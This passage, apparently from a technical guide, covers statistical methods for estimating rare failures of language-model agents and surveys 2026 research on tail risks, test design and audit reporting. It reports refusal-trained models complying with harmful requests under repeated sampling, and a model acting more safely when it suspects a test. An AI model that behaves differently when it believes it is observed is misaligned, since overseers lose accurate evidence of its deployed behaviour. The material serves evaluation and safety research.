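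Each copy of a saved run needs fresh randomness. If the software restores the random seed along with everything else, ten copies will produce the same run ten times. A cache that stores the model's replies has the same effect. Agents that always choose their most probable word will also behave identically unless something in the environment differs.

Splitting needs a severity score that rises before the failure. In the refund example, splitting on the daily loss would mostly copy busy days, so how long agents rely on a cancelled approval is again the better score. Splitting helps little if a failure depends on one very improbable choice with nothing leading up to it. Collective failures often build up over many messages, so they suit splitting better than a single bad reply does.

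In the conformity example, the majority margin is a natural score. The tester could set levels between an even split and the tipping point, but the last level must be the bad state, because about half the groups that reach the tipping point recover.

A poor score causes the same kind of error as a missed route in importance sampling. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) proves that the number of copies stays manageable only if the score meets a mathematical condition, and that the score also determines the variance. With fixed levels, the estimate is correct on average even if the score favours the wrong runs, but most repetitions will then give an estimate that is too low and a few will give one that is far too high.

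A tester who can't design a score by hand may be able to learn one from examples. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a system on labelled examples of failures and normal cases, then scores new cases by how close they are to the failures. On a test with handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of splitting with a conventional score. But this approach needs examples of the failure, so a tester would first have to find some by directed search.

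### Rare outputs of single language models

Several groups applied these methods to language models in 2026, mostly to the answers that one model gives to one prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a single answer per request can miss failures. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. When the models always chose their most probable word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of them and Qwen with 63.9%.

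To estimate these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, then reweighted the answers to correct for this. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, however, the 10,000 ordinary samples used for comparison contain only one harmful answer on average, so agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence of accuracy.

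In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate a rare event's probability by retraining a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. The penalty grows stronger when a few heavily weighted samples start to dominate the estimate. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most verifiable test, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect whether a fix slightly lowered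 the probability.

Reichherzer and colleagues study failures that a developer has made rarer by further training. Their method, ALE, compares the model before and after that training and exaggerates the difference in the opposite direction. The probability of each next token (a word or part of one) is proportional to

p_before × (p_before / p_after)^α.

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the original, and higher values make the failure more common. In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs. ALE estimates how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α by averaging how fast the log-probability of each failing answer changes. It then uses that slope to extrapolate in a straight line to α = −1, which gives an estimate of the trained model's log failure rate.

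This is a long extrapolation. If the true rate at α = −1 were 1 in 100,000, a 10% error in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of about 2.6. Even so, 37 of ALE's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, using up to about 1,000 labelled runs each. The same runs also allow an importance-sampling estimate, which was more accurate for short code that could fail in only one way. For longer code with several kinds of failure, it was sometimes far off, as expected when the altered model misses a route to failure.

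In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They cut a finished story at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result with a bias towards harder text. They repeated this with several strengths of bias and combined the results to estimate the probability of each level of difficulty. Because each story is an edited version of the last, the method can get stuck near one kind of failure. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

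Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also use splitting, but to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose one particular token. Their levels are based on how close the model's internal activations are to producing that token. At each level, they discard the activations that fall short, copy the rest and shift the copies slightly, while keeping them similar to activations that real inputs produce. They tested probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion on three models, with one, two and four layers. When over- and underestimates counted equally, the method was more accurate than the best alternative on two models and about equal on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to estimate too high. Searching for real inputs that produce the token often found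 none, which gave an estimate of zero. A zero from any of these methods is better treated as a failed search than as evidence of safety.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to splitting a run of agents. The tester pauses a batch of unfinished answers at intervals and sorts them into bins by how likely they seem to end in failure. Each bin then gets about the same number of continuations, which share the bin's total weight equally. If a bin with a weight of 0.02 gets ten continuations, each has a weight of 0.002. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the failing answers. This estimate is correct on average however the tester sorts the answers, but bad sorting makes it noisy. The tester can also change the definition of failure afterwards and reuse the same answers.

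*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses staged sampling to find prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. The method needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers tested it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 evaluations.

| Study | What varies by chance | Access required |
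|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The answer | Internal activations and token probabilities |
| Yang and colleagues | The answer | Model weights |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | The answer | Token probabilities before and after training |
| Dorman and colleagues | The answer | Ability to rewrite an answer from any point |
| Parulekar and Liu | The input | Internal activations |
| Liu and colleagues | The answer | Ability to continue a partial answer; activations for the sorting they used |
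| Eshra and colleagues | The input | Prompts and answers only |

### Extrapolating from extreme values

Another approach is to fit a curve to the worst scores seen so far and extend it to the failure. Extreme value theory supplies the curve. If S is the severity score, failure occurs at S = 1, and u is a high threshold below that, then

P(S ≥ 1) ≈ P(S ≥ u) × [1 + ξ(1 − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. A higher ξ means that extreme scores are more common.

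The shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs score above 0.5, and they exceed it by 0.08 on average. With ξ = 0, the formula becomes an exponential and the estimated failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. With ξ = 0.2 it is 9 in 100,000, and with ξ = −0.2 it is zero, because the curve ends at a score of 0.98. A hundred values can't reliably distinguish these shapes, since the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. The method also assumes that the same process produces both near misses and failures, so it would miss the jump in the refund example.

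Extrapolation is more useful for predicting how a known risk varies across new cases. Angell and colleagues used the harm rates of tested requests to predict the average and worst rates among untested ones. Dorman and colleagues describe similar work by Jones and colleagues (2025), who extrapolated from a small set of test prompts for Claude models to a much larger set of deployment prompts.

### Groups of interacting agents

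No published study appears to have used importance sampling or splitting to estimate the probability of a rare failure in a group of language-model agents. The closest work has other aims. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses records of past runs to predict when one agent's error will lead to another's. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) tries to reduce the highest risk scores in a multi-step workflow and compares the resulting scores with those under other safeguards.

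Importance sampling that alters the model's word choices will be hard to extend to groups of agents. Suppose 50 agents each act 50 times and write 100 tokens per action, for a total of 250,000 tokens per run. If the altered model raises the average squared weight by just 0.01% per token, without making the failure more likely, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of about 70 billion. Splitting avoids this problem because it never changes the model. A tester with hosted models should use importance sampling only for events in the environment with known probabilities, such as outages and delays, and use splitting for the agents' own choices.

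Researchers in other fields have long estimated the probability of rare failures in systems of interacting parts. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues estimated accident rates in simulated highway traffic 2 to 20 times faster with importance sampling than with plain sampling (*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, 2018). Clémençon, Cousien and colleagues applied both methods to epidemics (*On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis*, 2013). *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) notes that both need careful tuning when one power failure sets off others.

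*Network impact on persistence in a finite population dynamic diffusion model* (2014), a useful model for agent testing, simulates 100 farms that can lose a crop variety and get it back from their neighbours. Failure means that the variety disappears from every farm within 100 generations, and the severity score is based on how many farms still have it. To avoid a stage in which every copy falls short, the researchers kept launching copies until a fixed number, s, had reached the next level. If that took k copies, the stage contributes a factor of (s − 1)/(k − 1) to the probability estimate. These methods let them study settings where the chance of extinction was around 10⁻¹⁵.

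They did this for every combination of three loss rates, three exchange rates, three network densities and five types of network. In one setting, the variety survived with a probability above 0.6 on a network with strong hubs, but below 0.05 on three of the other types. No type of network was best in every setting. A tester could map the failure probability of a group of agents in the same way.

### Separating chance from assumptions

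A failure probability is always specific to a configuration, so the tester should report it as a function P(x) of the configuration x before giving summaries. These are the weighted average, Σ w(x)P(x), where w(x) is the share of real runs that use configuration x, and the worst case, max P(x).

These invented figures show what the average can hide:

| Configuration | Share of runs | Failure probability | Failures per million runs of the whole system |
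|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents, short memory | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 |
| 50 agents, long memory | 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 |

The average is 101 failures per million runs, or about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a customer who makes 1,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of a failure, but a customer who always uses 50 agents should expect ten failures in those runs. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs in both configurations has almost the same average, but none of its customers should expect ten failures in 1,000 runs.

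A tester learns little about the dangerous configuration by plain sampling from normal use. Of 30,000 runs, only about 300 would have 50 agents. Even if none of the 30,000 failed, the upper limit on the failure rate for groups of 50 would be 1 in 100. If the tester instead ran each configuration 15,000 times and saw no failures, the limit for each would be 1 in 5,000.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) found a similar effect with 5,694 prompts for a single model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from five to 150 barely changed the share of unsafe answers, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but doubled the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer, from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that produced an unsafe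 answer within 150.

Small changes in a configuration can also greatly change the probability of failure. In Zaker and colleagues' simulation, one car could notice the other only within a certain distance. Increasing that distance by about 10% reduced the collision probability from 1.9 in 10,000 to 5.4 in 10 million, a factor of about 350. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change a model's harm rate by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one configuration may therefore be of little use for predicting the failure probability of similar ones.

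As in a directed search, the tester should rerun the configuration that looked worst and estimate its failure rate from the new runs only. If 100 configurations all fail 1% of the time and the tester runs each 200 times, the worst will typically appear to fail about 3% of the time by chance. Even with fresh runs, the estimate covers only the configurations tested, and others may fail more often.

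### Whether the weights can be justified

Weights are easiest to defend for things the developer can count. Usage logs show how many customers run groups of 50, and service records show how often messages arrive late. But logs only cover past use, and customers may choose larger groups once they become cheaper. A new product has no logs.

Other assumptions are either true in every run or false in every run, so a probability assigned to them expresses the tester's belief rather than a frequency. For example, a tester might think there is a 1% chance that two models share a blind spot. Suppose the group always fails if they do and never fails otherwise. Its average failure probability is 1%, the same as for a system where each run has an independent 1% chance of failing. But over 1,000 runs, the independent system will fail about ten times, while the other will fail either every time or never.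 A developer could accept the first risk by planning for a few failures, but such planning wouldn't make the second acceptable. The tester should report the two possibilities separately and try to find out which is true.

The share of users who are hostile is also hard to know, so Wang and colleagues leave it as a variable, η, for which readers can substitute their own estimate. If an attacker's request succeeds 5% of the time and an ordinary one causes a violation once in a million, the overall rate is 0.05η + 0.000001(1 − η). That is about 51 per million when one user in 1,000 is hostile, and 1.5 per million when one in 100,000 is. Wang and colleagues tested their method on simulated mixtures of users and report an average error of 2.6% for η of at least 0.001. That figure is less precise than it looks because the reference values had an average uncertainty of about 28% either way.

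Some testers choose a distribution only because it is easy to sample from. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts from the vocabulary of another language model, and the estimated probabilities change substantially when they use a different one. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect in deployment. The same caution applies when a tester gives every configuration equal weight.

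When the weights are uncertain, it often helps to calculate how large a weight would change the decision. In the example with two configurations, suppose the developer will accept one failure in 1,000 runs. The average failure rate reaches that limit when about 10% of runs use 50 agents. The developer may not know whether the true share is 0.5% or 2%, but can probably tell whether it could reach 10%, and can set an alert for when it does.

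## Judging and reporting a stress test

Most people who rely on a stress test, such as buyers, managers and regulators, see only a report and never the runs themselves. A report of no collective failures is the hardest to judge, because the system may be safe or the test may have had little chance of finding a failure.

### A report with no failures

Suppose a company wants to buy a system of eight agents that handle refunds. The supplier reports that it ran the system 500 times at the default settings and found no collective failures.

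If the runs were independent and the supplier would have noticed any failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. A company that makes 10,000 runs a month could still have 60 failures a month. The limit also applies only to the default configuration, so the supplier would have got the same result even if groups of more than 30 agents always emptied the account.

If 1% of configurations produce a failure in half their runs, running 500 random configurations once each would have given a 92% chance of seeing that failure at least once.

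The buyer should ask the supplier how the test worked. The answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Supplier's answer | Consequence for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a failure, and over what period? | An overdrawn account within one simulated day | A loss that builds up over a week could not appear |
| How good is the detector? | It caught 10 of 20 known failures | The upper limit rises to about 1.2% |
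| Which factors stayed fixed? | Everything except the customers' requests | There is no evidence about larger groups, other models or longer memory |
| What ranges did the other factors cover? | Requests from $10 to $100 | There is no evidence about larger requests |
| Did several factors change together? | No | A failure that needs two changes could not appear |
| How many runs were independent? | 25 sets of requests, with 20 runs each | Up to 11% of request sets could cause a failure every time |
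| How hard did anyone search for failures? | Nobody did | Near misses led to no further runs |
| Did the testers plant known failures? | No | Nobody knows how likely the test was to find a failure |

The buyer should also ask for the highest severity score in the 500 runs. A maximum of 0.3 is more reassuring than one of 0.95, provided the score rises before a failure.

### Planting failures to test the method

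When a stress test finds no failures, that result is only as reliable as the test's ability to find them, and the most direct way to measure that ability is to plant some. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends testing the people who supervise agents this way. The organisation slips synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replayed near misses into the decisions awaiting approval, then counts how many the supervisors catch.

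Someone outside the test team can check each part of a stress test. To check the detector, they can insert doctored transcripts among the real ones. To check a sweep, they can write down a condition without telling the team, such as "more than 30 agents and a message delay of over a minute", and see afterwards whether any run met it. Checking a sweep takes no extra runs, but checking a directed search takes more work because it requires a copy of the system with a real flaw to find.

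The results show how much a clean report should change the buyer's mind. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the system has a serious failure. If the test finds 80% of such failures, a clean report lowers that chance to about 8%. If the test finds only 10% of them, a clean report lowers it to about 28%.

Planted failures probably make a test look better than it is, since people can plant only failures they have thought of. Estimates from only a few planted failures are also imprecise. If a test finds all ten planted failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 74% of similar failures.

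### How deployment differs from the test

Even a thoroughly tested system may change before customers use it. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues advise treating an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool as a different agent. They also recommend rechecking a language-model judge against human labels whenever the agents, their tasks or the judge changes. A test report should therefore list the exact model versions, prompts and tools. After each update, the developer should at least rerun the planted failures and the configurations that came closest to failing.

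Simulated customers are another weak point. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in a benchmark for customer service agents. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

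A tester can't correct for this with a single factor. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Most importantly for a stress test, simulated customers exposed different failures than real people did.

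Simulated workplaces can also be too tidy. *WorkWorlds* (2026) is a test environment that reconstructs a pharmaceutical company from its own records. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when experts had prepared the materials for each task, but 68.0% when they had to work with everything an employee could see.

Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) examines single models that control simulated robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. If every run of a stress test aroused suspicion, the measured rate could be well below the rate in deployment. However, suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, the model's reasoning described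 the situation as a simulated test, but it carried out the doubtful instruction anyway.

Measuring this suspicion is difficult. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts how often a model mentions a test unprompted and also asks it to tell test records from deployment records. It adds that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because models rarely do high-stakes work yet and could reasonably take such a task for a test. *Trilemma* (2026), which simulates a workplace with several agents, uses judges that read each agent's reasoning but not its messages. Testers of multi-agent systems should check the messages too, since one agent could tell the others that they are in a test. If a model shows little of its reasoning, as the GPT models did in *SayDo*, a lack of remarks about being tested is weak evidence that it suspected nothing.

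A deployed system may include agents that the company running it doesn't control, such as a personal agent that a customer sends to ask for a refund. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can easily overlook this and keep treating the system as their own. The tester can't know which model a customer will use or when it will change, so the test should include stand-ins, some of them hostile, built on several developers' models. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its own experiments, partly because they won't all be Claude models.

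Group size can change the result too. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents submitted code to a shared project. As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, the share of submissions that became part of the project fell, steeply so for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A test with only ten agents would have greatly overstated how well these two models worked together in large groups.

To allow for such gaps, the 2025 report suggests multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less well validated. The refund supplier saw no failures, and zero times any factor is zero, so the buyer should multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead. A factor of 10 would raise that limit from 0.6% to 6%. Choosing the factor takes judgement, and no factor can account for a failure that cannot happen in the simulator.

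### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues conclude that no test before deployment is enough, and recommend four stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do:

1. Simple simulated scenarios give early clues about how the agents interact.
2. A sandbox adds realistic constraints but has no connection to real systems.
3. A pilot puts the agents to real use on a small scale, with extra safeguards and supervision.
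4. Full deployment includes monitoring for known failures and ways to discover unknown ones.

If a stage's results contradict what the developer learned earlier, the developer should find out why before moving on. The extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination failures, because people step in before the failures develop. The developer should record every human correction and ask what would have happened without it.

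The researchers' 2026 report adds that a sandbox test should begin with few agents and few permitted actions. This limits the damage, but failures that occur only in large groups will then appear late, so simulated groups should reach the planned size before the pilot starts.

The 2025 report also addresses the supplier's approach. To explore tail risks (unlikely but severe outcomes), it recommends adversarial tests and deliberate interventions rather than many repeats under "nominal conditions". The refund example supports this advice. Ten times as many default runs would lower the upper limit from 0.6% to 0.06%, but only for one configuration. Normal runs are still needed to estimate how often a failure occurs.

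### The audit card and the call for audits

Ye and colleagues offer a more systematic way to report what a test covered. Their taxonomy, TRAILS, has 13 dimensions. Eight concern the design of a simulation:

- the model
- the agents' roles and goals
- their beliefs and reasoning
- their memory
- the rules of interaction
- any interventions
- the environment
- the size and make-up of the population.

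The other five concern presentation: format, the order and authority of instructions, wording, the way agents see past events, and the sequence of interactions.

The audit card, mentioned earlier, has five steps. This is how the refund supplier could complete it:

| Step | Entry for the refund system |
|---|---|
| State the claim | Groups of 2 to 50 agents overdraw the account in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs |
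| Classify each factor | Group size is a design factor, and prompt layout is a presentation factor |
| Register the tests in advance | Ranges, models, number of runs, failure criterion and factors left out |
| Report the results | Failure rates with upper limits, including those for the worst configurations |
| Limit the claim | The claim holds for up to 20 agents, and larger groups need more tests |

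The card also requires one of four verdicts. A claim is robust if it holds in every tested condition and the test was broad and precise enough. It is scope-limited if it holds only under some meaningful conditions, such as in small groups. It is implementation-sensitive if changing a supposedly irrelevant choice overturns it. Ye and colleagues gave this verdict to the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably. Any other claim is inconclusive, including any general claim of safety based on the supplier's 500 default runs.

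Two changes would make the card more suitable for stress tests. If a new prompt layout makes the agents fail, the card should record this as a failure of the system, not just a flaw in the simulation. TRAILS also leaves out measurement, but a report on rare failures needs a separate entry for the detector's errors.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) argue that researchers should claim no more than their audits support. An exploratory study needs only modest checks, a claim about causes needs more, and advice on policy needs the most. The standard also rises with the stakes and with how freely the agents can act. A claim that a system is safe to deploy should meet the highest standard, because people will act on it and one counterexample can refute it.

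The team's results show that one audit may not be enough. In May, they reported that GPT-5.2 agents interacted more with like-minded agents when the news feed grew from 5 posts to 10, and that a higher chance of acting in each round made no significant difference. In their later paper, the chance of acting had a significant effect and the length of the feed did not. The two papers used different statistical tests, but the estimated effect of the longer feed also fell, from 0.030 to 0.001. Both papers used 30 runs per condition. A tester should confirm the most important effects with new runs before deciding whether to keep a factor.

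### Objections to audits

Cost is the most common objection, and how serious it is depends on the kind of audit. Apart from the choice of model, TRAILS has 12 dimensions. An audit that changes one dimension at a time, testing two alternatives for each with 30 runs per condition on four models, takes 3,000 runs, including the baselines. At the earlier price of $2.50 per run, that costs $7,500. An audit of every combination would have to cover more than 500,000 configurations per model. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can concentrate on the factors most likely to affect their claim and list those they left out. This works for a researcher, who can make a weaker claim, but a developer still has to decide whether to deploy the system.

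An audit can also become a formality. A supplier could complete every line of the card after trying two nearly identical prompts. Ye and colleagues ask for a meaningful range of alternatives, but the supplier decides what is meaningful. Reid and colleagues note that looking for weaknesses conflicts with meeting a delivery date. They recommend that testers be independent of the developers, or have incentives that reward real stress testing over "superficial box ticking". An outsider can help expose a superficial test by planting failures, which such a test will miss.

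Technical sophistication can make a weak test look convincing. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "physics washing" for simulations whose rigorous environment makes agents seem credible when nobody has properly validated them. Sobol' indices with narrow error bars could similarly lend credibility to a stress test whose simulated customers behave nothing like real ones.

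That concern is part of a wider doubt about whether simulated groups resemble real ones. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* argues that language models tend to act like an "average persona". Of the 21 studies it reviews, fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people do, and most of those found less variation. Taillandier and colleagues consider even an exploratory simulation defensible only if the pattern it produces holds across new random seeds, reworded prompts and different models, and if evidence could prove that pattern wrong.

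These criticisms mainly concern models that stand in for people. Most of the agents in a stress test can be the same ones the company will deploy, so they don't need to resemble people. The criticisms still apply to the simulated customers, and they are serious because unusual customers may be the ones who trigger rare failures. They weaken a clean result more than a discovered failure, because the tester can replay a discovered failure with real people.

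### A plan for 20,000 runs

This plan assumes ten factors, a usable severity score and no failures known in advance. At $2.50 per run, it costs $50,000.

| Stage | Runs | Use | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,000 (5%) | 25 varied configurations, 40 runs each | Forty runs have a 98.5% chance of showing an outcome that occurs in a tenth of them, which is enough to find the main regimes and check the detector |
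| One at a time | 2,000 (10%) | Five levels of each factor, 20 runs each, from two very different baselines | Sweeps find thresholds with few runs but miss most combinations |
| Global | 7,000 (35%) | 600 runs for the Morris method, 3,500 for Sobol' indices of the four strongest factors, and 2,900 random configurations | Only this stage covers combinations that nobody suspected |
| Search | 4,000 (20%) | Two searches of up to 1,000 runs, 500 runs on a copy with a planted flaw, 500 with injected faults, and 1,000 to replay and simplify failures | Searches can succeed quickly, but confirming and explaining a failure takes many repeats |
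| Estimation | 6,000 (30%) | 3,000 normal runs and 3,000 for multilevel splitting | A rate needs far more runs than a single example does |

The 3,000 normal runs should follow the expected mix of customers. If none fails, the upper limit on the average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The splitting runs are enough for three repetitions of five stages, with 200 runs in each stage. If a tenth of the runs pass each stage, the estimated probability is 1 in 100,000, with an error of about 27% in the ideal case and possibly much more in practice.

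The 2,900 random configurations have about a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000 across the tested ranges. The chance falls to 25% for a failure that occurs in one run in 10,000, so finding it will probably depend on the directed searches.

The tester should change these shares as results come in. If the pilot already produces failures, most of the search runs should go to explaining them and estimating their rate. If no severity score predicts failure, directed search and splitting will help little. Moving their 5,000 runs to random configurations would raise the random sweep's chance of finding the one-in-10,000 failure from 25% to 55%.
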